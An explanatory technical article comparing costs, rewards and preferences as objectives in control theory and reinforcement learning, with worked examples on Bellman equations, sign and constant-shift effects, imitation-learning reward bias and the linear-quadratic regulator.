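# Cost, reward and preference as objectives in control theory and reinforcement learning

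## What are a cost, a reward and a preference?

In control theory and reinforcement learning, an objective is the part of a problem that specifies what a system should achieve through its actions. The system, such as a thermostat, a robot arm or a chess program, makes a series of choices, and each choice changes the situation for the next. Control theory grew out of engineering and usually starts from a mathematical model of the machine. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results.

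Researchers in these fields write objectives in three ways. A cost is a number assigned to each step, and the system should keep the total as low as possible. A reward is also a number assigned to each step, but the total should be as high as possible. A preference is someone's judgement of which of two courses of behaviour is better, and it needs no numbers. One form can often be translated into another, but they come with different assumptions about what the system has to work with at the start and who supplies the feedback. A translation that ignores those assumptions can go wrong.

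### States, actions and policies

The state of a system is what one needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next, given its future inputs. For a mechanical system, the state is typically the positions and velocities, and for an electrical circuit it is the currents in the inductors and the charges on the capacitors (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017, *Kalman on dynamics and control*). An action is a choice available to the system in a given state, such as a motor voltage or a move in a board game. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

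A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on how the state is described rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait or (when the charge is low) to go home and recharge. Searching on a low battery leaves the charge low with some fixed probability; otherwise the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. If the chance of the battery dying also depended on how long ago the robot last recharged, the designer would have to add that time to the state.

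Terms and notation vary by field. Control engineers speak of a controller acting on a plant, while reinforcement learning researchers speak of an agent acting in an environment (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). In *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, Powell traces $s$ for state, $a$ for action and $r$ for reward to the literature on discrete Markov decision processes. Optimal control classically uses $x$ for state and $u$ for control.

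### A robot in a corridor

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and must reach cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. A move from cell $x$ costs $x+1$ in either direction, so moves cost more closer to the goal. In cell 5 the robot can stop permanently at no cost.

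The direct walk has a total cost of $1+2+3+4+5=15$. A robot that always moves left stays in cell 0 and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite.

A value function gives the total for every starting point at once. Write $J_\pi(x)$ for the total cost from cell $x$ under policy $\pi$. For the policy "always right", work backwards from the goal: $J_\pi(5)=0$, $J_\pi(4)=5$, $J_\pi(3)=4+5=9$, and then 12, 14 and 15 for cells 2, 1 and 0. Each entry is the cost of one step plus the entry for the cell where that step ends:

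$$J_\pi(x) = c(x,\pi(x)) + J_\pi(x').$$

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Here $c$ is the step cost and $x'$ the next cell. The best achievable total, $J^*$, obeys a similar equation in which the robot picks the cheaper action:

$$J^*(x) = \min_u \left[\, c(x,u) + J^*(x') \,\right].$$

The numbers just computed pass this test. From cell 4, moving right gives $5+0=5$ and moving left gives $5+9=14$. From cell 0, moving right gives $1+14=15$ and moving left gives $1+15=16$. Moving right is also better from the other three cells, so "always right" is the best policy. This check takes two sums per cell instead of a comparison among infinitely many possible walks. It is enough because the rest of a best walk, from any point along it, must itself be a best walk from that point. Otherwise, replacing the rest with a better walk would improve the whole. This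 is Bellman's principle of optimality. Computing values this way, from the solutions of smaller problems, is called dynamic programming.

Two complications are missing from the corridor. The first is chance. When an action can lead to several next states, the Bellman equation uses the average of their values, weighted by probability. The other is that many tasks have no end, and then totals can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies a cost or reward. The discounted total of a course of rewards, its return, is

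$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. Murphy offers an interpretation: discounting by $\gamma$ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. In a task whose length is fixed and known there is no need for it, and one can set $\gamma=1$. With rewards, chance and discounting all included, the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

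$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \,\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the largest expected return from state $s$ and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$.

### The same errand, specified three ways

To state the errand as a cost, the designer writes down $c(x,u)=x+1$ and gives it to a computer, along with the rule for how moves change the cell. The computer can then calculate the result of a move, such as going left from cell 3, without moving the robot. It fills in the table of values and reads off the policy before the robot takes its first step. In engineering, the numbers usually stand for measurable quantities such as time, energy, distance or money, so a total of 15 might mean 15 joules.

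Without the formula and the map, the robot starts in cell 0 with two actions whose effects it doesn't know. It tries one, receives a reward of −1 and moves to cell 1. It tries the other, receives −2 and returns to cell 0. These rewards are the earlier costs with the sign reversed, but the robot learns each one only by acting. It has not yet learned that cell 5 exists or that the costs stop there. This is the standard setting in reinforcement learning, where the learner starts without knowing the reward function or the dynamics and receives one sample of the reward after each action.

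A learner can start with more or less knowledge of its problem. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it at will, and they add that an agent can know about things beyond its control. It might know exactly how its rewards arise and still face a hard problem, much as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it. Georgiev and colleagues describe an intermediate case, where the algorithm has no model but somebody can place the robot directly in any cell. In the corridor, ten trials (two moves from each of five cells) would then reveal all the costs and the complete map, and the planner's method could be applied from there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot has to walk to a cell before it can try a move there. If chance affects the results, one trial of each move is not enough.

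The learner must find out how the world works and decide what to do. LaValle (2020), in *Terminology*, observes that the name "reinforcement learning" covers only the first task, and that "reinforcement planning" might be just as reasonable. The word "reinforcement" comes from the habit of writing objectives as rewards. LaValle suggests that if the field had minimised costs instead, "cost-based learning" would have been a suitable name.

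For the third version, put a judge at the side of the corridor. The judge watches two walks:

- Walk A visits cells 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
- Walk B visits cells 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5.

Walks A and B both take seven moves and double back once. Walk A doubles back where steps have a low cost, for a total cost of 18, while walk B doubles back near the goal, for a total of 24. A judge who cares about what the cost measures will pick A. The learner receives only that choice, without the two costs or the difference between them, and has no indication of which step made walk B worse.

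A preference relation is the whole ordering: for any two behaviours (or lotteries over behaviours), it specifies which is at least as good. A comparison is one observed judgement. People get tired, misjudge close calls and contradict themselves, so a comparison is only noisy evidence about the relation. Learning methods commonly represent this noise with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their scores. The judge is also outside the environment, so while the corridor returns a reward on every move, somebody has to ask the judge for a comparison and wait for the answer.

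Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a numeric reward typically takes a human expert a lot of hand-tuning, and that pairwise comparisons are often more intuitive to give. Chess annotators, for example, routinely mark one move as better than another, but few would care to say by how many points. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add that a reward's designer has to think about its effect on the progress of learning as well as on the final behaviour.

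| | Who supplies the signal | When | On what scale | What is assumed known | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The designer, as a formula | Before the system acts | Usually physical units or money | The cost function and a model of the system | A policy with the smallest expected total cost |
| Reward | The environment, by a rule that a designer usually wrote | After each action | Numbers with no fixed unit | The available actions and the current state, but neither the reward function nor the dynamics | A policy with the largest expected return |
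| Preference | A judge outside the environment | After the judge has seen two behaviours | None, only which is better | The behaviours shown; some methods also need a model of the dynamics | A policy that the preference relation ranks at least as high as any other |

The rows describe the habits of research communities, and exceptions are easy to find. One of Sutton and Barto's own examples gives a robot in a maze a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes, which is effectively a time cost. The entries under "scale" are the most contentious. Georgiev and colleagues complain that rewards are inspired by animal conditioning and that designers often adjust them until the robot does what they want. They advocate "truecost", a cost that maps directly onto the physics of the system or onto money. Their criticism is fair for some practice, but hardly for the theory. Sutton and Barto give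 much the same warning that designers should use the reward to specify what they want done, not how to do it, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to do that and lose the game.

### Where the three came from

The cost tradition took its modern form around 1960. Bellman had introduced dynamic programming in the 1950s to solve sequential decision problems efficiently. Control theory at that time dealt mostly with single-input, single-output systems whose properties did not change over time, and engineers analysed them by their response to signals of different frequencies. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published three papers that, in Bernhard and Deschamps's account, transformed the field. One contained the Kalman filter. Another made the internal state central to the definition of a linear system. The third took a linear system with known equations and derived the control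 law that minimises a performance index, which adds up squared outputs and squared control inputs. The designer has both the equations and the index before the machine runs. The Apollo lunar programme used the theory almost immediately.

Reinforcement learning has roots in the study of how animals learn by trial and error. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine with a "pleasure-pain system" that would make tentative choices permanent or cancel them. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built MENACE, which learned noughts and crosses with one matchbox per board position. Coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and after a game Michie added beads to the boxes used in play or took some away. In 1989 Chris Watkins's Q-learning combined trial-and-error learning with dynamic programming, which is based on Bellman's equations, and during the 1990s the combination became a field with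 its own textbooks. Earlier researchers had estimated a model from data and then planned with it. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the new step was to do both at once, improving the policy while still learning what the actions do.

Preference-based reinforcement learning dates from about 2011. Some early methods learned to rank whole policies, while others learned to rank the actions available in a state. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal framework for ranking actions and tried it in two case studies. They derived preferences from the observed utilities of trajectories, so the studies tested whether a learner can use an ordering but didn't test how well people can supply one. Human judges have since become common, and Murphy's overview counts reward models learned from human feedback among the standard tools for training language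 models.

### What a reward of 7 means

Unlike a cost of 7 joules, a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains why by an analogy with language. Linguists separate the form of a sentence from its meaning, and two sentences of different form can describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the words of a goal and values as the sentences composed from them. On this account, the meaning is an ordering of policies from better to worse. A reward of 7 therefore has meaning only once someone says how rewards combine and what ordering the result stands for.

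The rule for combining rewards can change which sequence is better. Abel and Ho use the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 as an example. Under a plain sum it is worth 5, more than the sequence 3, 0, 0, 0, which is worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first sequence is worth only 2, while the second is still worth 3.

Even with the rule settled, the numbers are partly arbitrary. Abel and Ho rely on a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a preference relation over lotteries satisfies certain axioms, one can assign each outcome a utility so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing how the lotteries are ranked.

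The corridor shows what that freedom allows and what it rules out. Scoring the direct walk, walk A and walk B by minus their total cost gives −15, −18 and −24. Doubling each score and adding 100 gives 70, 64 and 52. A third scale, with scores of 0, −2 and −3, also puts the walks in the same order. Suppose the judge can choose between walk A for certain and a coin toss between the direct walk and walk B. The toss averages −19.5 against −18 for walk A on the first scale, and 61 against 64 on the second, so walk A is better on both. On the third scale, the toss averages −1.5 against −2, so the toss is better. The first two scales therefore express the same preference and the third expresses a different one, but comparing only walks that are certain to happen would not reveal the difference.

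A designer can therefore start with either the form or the ordering. Writing down a cost or a reward sets the form, which implies an ordering that may not be the one the designer wanted. Someone who collects comparisons starts with the ordering and must then find a form to represent it. Abel and Ho think reinforcement learning has started with the form by default largely because this makes computation easy, since dynamic programming applies directly when each reward depends only on the latest step. Theorists who start with preferences have so far said much less about how hard an ordering is to compute with, or how long it takes to write down.

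## Is a reward only a cost with its sign changed?

For most objectives, a cost with its sign changed works as a reward. The corridor robot's rewards were its negated costs, and the direct walk was best under both. Bagnell and Boots, in *Markov Decision Problems*, call the two interchangeable, provided that minimising is also swapped for maximising. But people who switch from costs to rewards often change something else at the same time. They replace a cost for every step with a reward at the end, or they add a constant to make all the numbers positive. Unlike a change of sign, these edits can alter which behaviour is best and whether the usual algorithms find it.

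### Why the sign alone makes no difference

Georgiev and colleagues prove the equivalence for every objective that is linear in the sequence of step costs. Write $h$ for the sequence of step costs that a policy produces and $\mathcal{L}$ for the rule that turns a sequence into a single number. Linearity implies that $\mathcal{L}(-h) = -\mathcal{L}(h)$. Suppose a policy with costs $h^*$ is at least as cheap as any other, so that $\mathcal{L}(h^*) \le \mathcal{L}(h)$ for every $h$ the system can produce. Then

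$$\mathcal{L}(-h^*) = -\mathcal{L}(h^*) \ge -\mathcal{L}(h) = \mathcal{L}(-h),$$

and the same policy has the largest total reward when the rewards are $-h$. The steps also work in reverse. The result covers total cost, discounted cost, long-run average cost and the expected values of all three.

The proof uses only one consequence of linearity, so it doesn't cover objectives that lack that property. Suppose a designer wants to minimise the largest step cost. Of two walks with step costs 3, 3 and 1, 4, the first is better, because its largest cost is 3 rather than 4. If the designer negates the costs and maximises the largest reward, the second walk wins, because its largest reward is −1 and the first walk's is −3. To keep the original ranking, the designer has to maximise the *smallest* reward, which means changing the rule for combining steps as well as the sign. Similarly, if an objective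 adds a penalty for variance to the cost, that penalty must be subtracted from the reward.

An infinite sequence of rewards may also have no total to negate, as with 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* excludes such cases by requiring the expected sum of the positive rewards to be finite for every starting state and every policy. A total can then be minus infinity, but calculating it never requires subtracting one infinity from another.

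### When all the numbers have one sign

Bagnell and Boots describe a robot in a maze that incurs a cost of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. A route of $k$ moves costs $k$, so the shortest route is best. They then consider a reward of 0 for each move and 100 for entering the goal. Routes of 10 and 10,000 moves now both earn 100, so the objective no longer favors the shorter one. The reward that matches the original cost is −1 per step, not 100 at the end. A discount factor makes shorter routes preferable again in this case, although discounting can also make a robot miss its goal altogether.

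Designers usually make costs non-negative and often make rewards non-negative too, but these two habits lead to different problems. Dimitri Bertsekas, who has written standard textbooks on dynamic programming, describes the difference as one of timing. Suppose that there is no discounting and that the system can enter a terminal state, after which no more costs or rewards accrue. With non-negative costs, the incentive is to reach that state as soon as possible. With non-positive costs, which are equivalent to non-negative rewards, the incentive is to reach it as late as possible, because each further step might add reward.

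The established names for these cases are confusing because they refer to the sign of the reward. David Blackwell's *Positive dynamic programming* (1967) covers non-negative rewards, and Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966) covers rewards of zero or less. An engineer who minimises fuel, a cost that is never negative, is therefore doing negative dynamic programming.

Blackwell and Strauch each proved a theorem about the Bellman equation, and Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives short proofs of both. Blackwell's theorem gives a test for whether a proposed policy is optimal. If rewards are non-negative, the policy is optimal exactly when its value function satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy. When the equation holds, deviating from the policy for one step and then going back to it gains nothing. Repeating the argument shows that the same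 is true of deviating for $n$ steps. Since the policy earns at least zero after the deviation ends, the reward that any other policy earns over $n$ steps can't exceed the proposed policy's value. Letting $n$ grow extends this bound to the other policy's total reward.

Ross uses this to settle questions about gambling. A player with $i$ dollars wants to reach $N$ dollars before going broke, and may bet any whole number of dollars up to the current fortune. Reaching $N$ counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0, so the expected return is the probability of success. In a fair game, a player who always bets one dollar succeeds with probability $i/N$. Betting $k$ dollars once and then going back to one-dollar bets gives

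$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{i+k}{N} + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{i-k}{N} = \frac{i}{N},$$

which is no better. By Blackwell's theorem, one-dollar bets are optimal, and there is no need to examine the enormous number of other strategies.

By Strauch's theorem, if costs are non-negative, a policy is optimal when it chooses, in every state, an action that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation for the optimal values $J^*$. Following this policy for $n$ steps and then continuing almost optimally gives a total cost arbitrarily close to $J^*$. Since no later cost is negative, the cost of the first $n$ steps is at most this total. Letting $n$ grow shows that the policy's total cost is at most $J^*$, so the policy is optimal.

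Both proofs use the sign of the numbers to ignore what happens after step $n$, and neither theorem survives when the sign is reversed.

| Undiscounted total | Rewards ≥ 0 ("positive") | Costs ≥ 0 ("negative") |
|---|---|---|
| When to enter a free terminal state | As late as possible | As soon as possible |
| Is a policy optimal if its values satisfy the Bellman equation? | Always | Not always |
| Is a policy optimal if it takes the best action according to the optimal values? | Not always | Always |

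### Two states are enough for trouble

Ross shows how Blackwell's check can fail with costs, using an example with two states. Bertsekas has a more general version, in which the cost of one move can be any number $b$. In state 1, the system can stay where it is at no cost or leave for the terminal state at a cost of $b$. The terminal state is free. The Bellman equation for state 1 is

$$J(1) = \min\left[\,J(1),\; b\,\right],$$

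and every number up to and including $b$ solves it. So the equation alone doesn't determine the answer.

When $b=1$, there is a charge for leaving, so the best policy is to stay forever and the optimal cost is 0. Value iteration, the standard method, starts with a guess and repeatedly substitutes the current value into the right-hand side of the equation. If the guess is 0, it stays at 0, which is correct. If the guess is 0.6, it stays at 0.6, and if the guess is 5, it moves to 1 and stays there.

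Policy iteration instead computes the values of its current policy, then switches to whatever action looks best according to those values. Suppose it starts with "leave", which costs 1. Staying for one step and then leaving also costs $0+1=1$, so the two actions tie. If the algorithm keeps its current action in a tie, it stops with a policy that costs 1 even though a policy with cost 0 is available.

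With $b=-1$, leaving earns a prize of 1 and is the best policy, so the optimal cost is −1. Value iteration now does better, because it reaches the optimal cost in one step from any guess of −1 or more. A lower guess, such as −3, is too optimistic and never changes. Policy iteration starting from "stay" computes a value of 0 and switches to "leave", which gives −1. But under "leave", staying for one step and then leaving also gives −1, so there is another tie. An algorithm that breaks this tie in favour of staying returns to a value of 0, switches to leaving again and oscillates forever.

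| | Optimal policy and cost | Value iteration sticks at a wrong value | Policy iteration can |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ | Stay, 0 | From any guess except 0 | Stop at "leave" |
| $b=-1$ | Leave, −1 | From any guess below −1 | Alternate between "leave" and "stay" |

The ties occur because the algorithms compare leaving now with leaving one step later, and waiting one step adds no cost, so the two are equally good. Never leaving avoids the cost of leaving when $b=1$ and forfeits the reward when $b=-1$, but comparing one step at a time can't detect this.

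Adding a waiting cost or a discount removes the ambiguity. If staying costs a small amount $\varepsilon>0$ per step, then $J(1)=\min[\varepsilon+J(1),\,b]$ has only one finite solution, $b$, so leaving is the right choice even when $b=1$. If there is a discount factor $\gamma<1$, then $J(1)=\min[\gamma J(1),\,b]$ also has a single solution, which matches the original answers of 0 for the charge and −1 for the prize. Ross also shows that Blackwell's check is safe with costs if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps before the system stops. With finitely many states and actions, the check is safe if the policy's action is strictly better than every alternative in every state, a condition that "leave" fails because of the tie.

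### A prize for stopping and a loss for stopping

Ross uses an example from Strauch to show the opposite failure, in which the optimal values are known but acting on them can produce a bad policy. At step $k$ a player can either stop and collect a prize of $1-1/k$ or continue to the next step for no immediate reward. The prize is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Stopping one step later always gives a larger prize, but a player who never stops gets nothing, so no policy is optimal.

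The optimal values still exist as suprema, and they equal 1 at every step because the player can get as close to 1 as desired. The Bellman equation at step $k$ is $1=\max[\,1-1/k,\;1\,]$, where the second, larger entry is the value of going on. A player who follows the equation therefore never stops and ends up with 0, the worst possible result.

If we now subtract 1 from every prize, stopping at step $k$ means a loss of $1/k$, and going on is still free. Stopping at step 100 is still better than stopping at step 10, and by the same amount as before. But never stopping still gives a total of 0, which is now better than any loss, so an optimal policy exists, which is never to stop. The optimal cost is 0 at every step, and a player who follows the Bellman equation now acts optimally by going on.

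The subtraction had this effect because it lowered some totals and not others. A player who never stops never collects a prize, so lowering the prizes doesn't affect that player. An entry fee of 1, charged to everyone at the start, would have lowered every total by the same amount. Never stopping would then have been worth −1, still the worst result, and there would still have been no optimal policy. Changing the sign, by negating the original prizes and minimising, also leaves the problem unchanged.

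### When no fixed rule is good enough

So far a policy has been a fixed rule from states to actions. Whether such a rule is good enough also depends on the sign, at least when there are infinitely many states or actions. (If both are finite, Feinberg notes, an optimal fixed rule exists.)

With non-negative rewards the difficulty is fairly mild. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming A Critique*, goes through an example of Blackwell's. A player at level $n$ can cash in for $2^n-1$ dollars or take a gamble, which leads to level $n+1$ with probability one half and otherwise ends the game with nothing. Gambling $k$ times and then cashing in is worth

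$$\frac{2^{n+k}-1}{2^k} = 2^n - 2^{-k},$$

so each additional gamble adds a little, and the total can approach $2^n$ without reaching it. A fixed rule either never cashes in, and earns nothing, or cashes in at some level $n_0$. At that level it earns $2^{n_0}-1$, a full dollar below the ceiling. No fixed rule is within, say, 50 cents of the ceiling at every level.

The shortfall can, though, be made as small as one likes as a percentage of the ceiling. The rule "gamble below level 10, cash in from level 10 upwards" earns at least $1-2^{-10}$ of the ceiling, or more than 99.9%, from every starting level. Donald Ornstein proved a general result in 1969. If rewards are non-negative, optimal values are finite and the list of states is countable, then for any chosen percentage above zero, some fixed rule comes within that percentage of the best possible return from every state.

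With costs, a fixed rule can do far worse. In an example of Ornstein's that Peerzada also describes, the player repeatedly picks a whole number $n$. With probability $1/n$ the player loses a dollar and the game is over; otherwise the player has to pick again. Anyone who always picks the same number, however large, loses the dollar eventually. But a player who picks 200, then 400, then 800 and so on has a total risk of at most

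$$\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{800}+\cdots=\frac{1}{100},$$

and an expected loss of no more than one cent. A percentage guarantee is no use here because the best possible loss is zero. This doesn't contradict Strauch's theorem, which requires an action that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation. Every $n$ carries some risk, and a larger $n$ always carries less, so there is no such action. According to Feinberg, with a countable list of states this is the only kind of situation in which fixed rules fall short of the best value in a negative problem.

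Because of these differences, Feinberg reports, textbooks on undiscounted problems treated the positive and negative cases in separate chapters, and for a long time it wasn't clear how even to state a common theory. Most robots and programs have finitely many states and actions in practice, so the missing optimal policies are mainly a warning about idealised models, while the two-state example is more relevant to real systems.

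### Adding the same number to every step

Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole outcome does not change the preferences those utilities represent. Adding a constant $d$ to the reward at every *step* also preserves preferences if all courses of behaviour have the same number of steps, but it can change them if the numbers differ.

In a discounted problem that never ends, they do. Every policy gains $d/(1-\gamma)$, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. If an episode can end after $T$ steps, the gain is only

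$$d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant $d=1$ to the reward at every step, with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$, raises the return of a 5-step episode by about 4.1 and that of a 50-step episode by about 9.9. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes. Without discounting, the return of an episode of $T$ steps changes by $dT$.

In the corridor, adding a constant $d$ to the reward for every move changes the best policy once $d$ reaches 1. The robot's reward for a move from cell $x$ is $-(x+1)$, so the direct walk of five moves has a return of −15. The end of the task stays at 0. If $d$ is below 1, every move still has a negative reward, so wandering forever has a return of $-\infty$ and the direct walk remains best. At $d=1$, the direct walk has a return of −10, but a robot that keeps bumping into the wall in cell 0 receives $-1+1=0$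 at every step, for a return of 0, so staying there is better than walking to the end. At $d=2$, the robot receives 1 for every bump.

A shift in the other direction can make the robot abandon the walk. Suppose cell 0 also has a trapdoor, which ends the task in one step at a cost of 20. The direct walk costs 15, so the robot walks. If 2 is then added to the cost of every step, perhaps to make the robot finish sooner, the walk costs 25 and the trapdoor 22, so the robot takes the trapdoor. Adding any amount $d$ above 1.25 has this effect, because $15+5d$ is then greater than $20+d$.

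The end of a task can be treated as an absorbing state, which the system never leaves and where it receives 0 forever. Adding $d$ to every other step but not to that 0 changes the value of finishing relative to continuing. In a discounted problem, adding $d$ in the absorbing state too would not change how policies rank. Costs in physical units offer some protection against this problem because the final 0 can be a measured value, as when a robot has switched itself off and uses no energy. A reward fitted to data has no such fixed zero. For example, comparisons between clips of equal length can't be used to identify a constant shift.

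### Reward bias in imitation learning

In 2018 this problem turned up in a family of algorithms that learn from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from an expert demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner receives a higher reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Researchers had used several formulas for turning $D$ into a reward, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the formulas differ in sign:

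- $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for every step survived.
- $\log D$ is never positive, so it acts as a penalty for every step.
- $\log D-\log(1-D)$ can have either sign. Early in training it tends to be negative, because an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert.

In each case the algorithms implicitly gave a reward of 0 after an episode ended. The choice of reward formula therefore favoured either long or short episodes before the discriminator had learned anything about the expert.

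Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the survival bonus with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Take the formula $-\log(1-D)$ and a discriminator that has learned to separate these two behaviours as well as possible. It gives $D=1/2$ for the move from 1 to 2 and $D=2/3$ for the move to the goal. In natural logarithms, the rewards are about 0.69 and 1.10. The step back earns 0, because the expert never takes it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the returns are

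$$\text{expert: } 0.69+0.99\times1.10\approx1.78,$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.69+0+0.99^2\times0.69+0.99^3\times1.10\approx2.44.$$

The learner does better by going round the loop than by copying the expert. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for the move from 1 to 2 were less than $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma$ times the reward for the move to the goal. That factor is about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$, but the actual ratio of the two rewards is 0.63. With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far lower than the values people normally use.

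In their experiments, the bias sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On Hopper, a simulated task that rewards the robot for staying in the episode, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5. The learner saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at each step. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat a method that copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the expert.

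The same formula hurt performance on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The learner failed completely when given 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to stop assuming that the end of an episode is worth 0. They added absorbing states, marked by an extra input, to both the expert's and the learner's recorded trajectories, and let the discriminator assign those states a reward like any others. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator treats being finished as expert behaviour and rewards it accordingly. With this change, the learner quickly picked up the Kuka tasks from the human demonstrations. The researchers also tried computing the value of the absorbing state directly, as $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ for a learned reward $r$, but training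 was much less stable.

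## What does a control engineer gain by writing down a cost?

The imitation learners went wrong because their algorithms gave the end of an episode a value of 0 that nobody had chosen. In optimal control, the designer chooses that zero. The standard problem has a target, such as a robot arm at rest in the right position, where the system can stay forever at no cost. Each step spent away from the target usually has a positive cost. The total cost over an infinite future can then be finite without a discount factor, if the system approaches the target fast enough.

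As in the corridor, the designer also has a model and calculates the policy, here called a feedback rule, before the machine runs. The machine does not measure the cost. These assumptions give the designer an explicit rule, a proof that the rule brings the system to the target, and a few weights to adjust. All three are easiest to see in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), where the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic in state and control.

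### The regulator in one dimension

Let $x$ be a deviation from the target. Left alone, it grows by 20% per step, and the control $u$ adds to it or subtracts from it:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad c(x,u) = x^2 + u^2.$$

Bertsekas solves this problem for general coefficients in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The optimal cost has the form $J^*(x)=px^2$, so the designer has to find only one number, $p$. The Bellman equation becomes

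$$px^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + u^2 + p(1.2x+u)^2 \,\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{1.2p}{1+p}\,x, \qquad x' = \frac{1.2}{1+p}\,x.$$

Putting this back into the Bellman equation and dividing by $x^2$ leaves

$$p = 1 + \frac{1.44p}{1+p}, \quad\text{or}\quad p^2 - 1.44p - 1 = 0.$$

This is the Riccati equation for the problem, which is just the Bellman equation restricted to quadratic functions. It has two roots.

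| Root $p$ | Control | Next state | Starting from $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | $u=-0.79x$ | $0.41x$ | 4.1, 1.7, 0.7, … |
| −0.51 | $u=+1.26x$ | $2.46x$ | 24.6, 60.5, 148.9, … |

The correct root is 1.95. It gives a total cost of 195 from $x=10$, and the deviation shrinks to 41% of its size at each step. The root −0.51 gives a total of −51, which is impossible because no step has a negative cost. Under its control law, $u=1.26x$, the first step costs $2.59x^2$ and each later step costs 6.05 times as much as the one before, so the true total is infinite. The geometric series formula, $1/(1-r)$, is valid only for $r$ between −1 and 1, and misapplying it with $r=6.05$ gives $2.59/(1-6.05)=-0.51$.

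Value iteration converges to the right root. Starting from $p=0$, repeated substitution gives 1, 1.72, 1.91 and 1.95. Even starting from −0.5, close to the wrong root, it gives −0.44, −0.13 and 0.78, and then rises to 1.95.

The finished controller multiplies the measured deviation by −0.79. It can work even if the model is fairly inaccurate. If the deviation actually grew by 50% per step instead of the modeled 20%, each step would multiply it by $1.5-0.79=0.71$, and the system would still settle.

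### The optimal cost is a proof of stability

A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path. It works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction: if the energy keeps draining away, the ball must end up at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path. The difficulty is usually in finding such a function. An engineer who has solved an undiscounted optimal control problem already has one, because the Bellman equation under the optimal rule rearranges to

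$$J^*(x') - J^*(x) = -\left(x^2 + u^2\right).$$

The optimal cost $J^*$ falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. It can't fall below zero, so the step costs add up to no more than its starting value. From $x=10$, the squares of the deviations therefore sum to at most 195, and the deviations must shrink to zero. This argument doesn't require linear dynamics, but it does require that there be no discounting, since a discount factor can allow $J^*$ to rise along a path.

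An approximate cost can be enough. Bertsekas shows that choosing controls by looking one step ahead with a function $\tilde J$ gives a stable policy if

$$\tilde J(x) \ge \min_u \left[\, c(x,u) + \tilde J(x') \,\right]$$

in every state. The cost of any stable policy meets this condition. Suppose an engineer guesses the rule $u=-0.5x$, which costs $2.45x^2$, about 26% more than the optimum. Looking one step ahead with $\tilde J = 2.45x^2$ produces the rule $u=-0.85x$, which costs $1.964x^2$, only 0.6% more than the optimum. Bertsekas explains the large improvement by showing that this lookahead is a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

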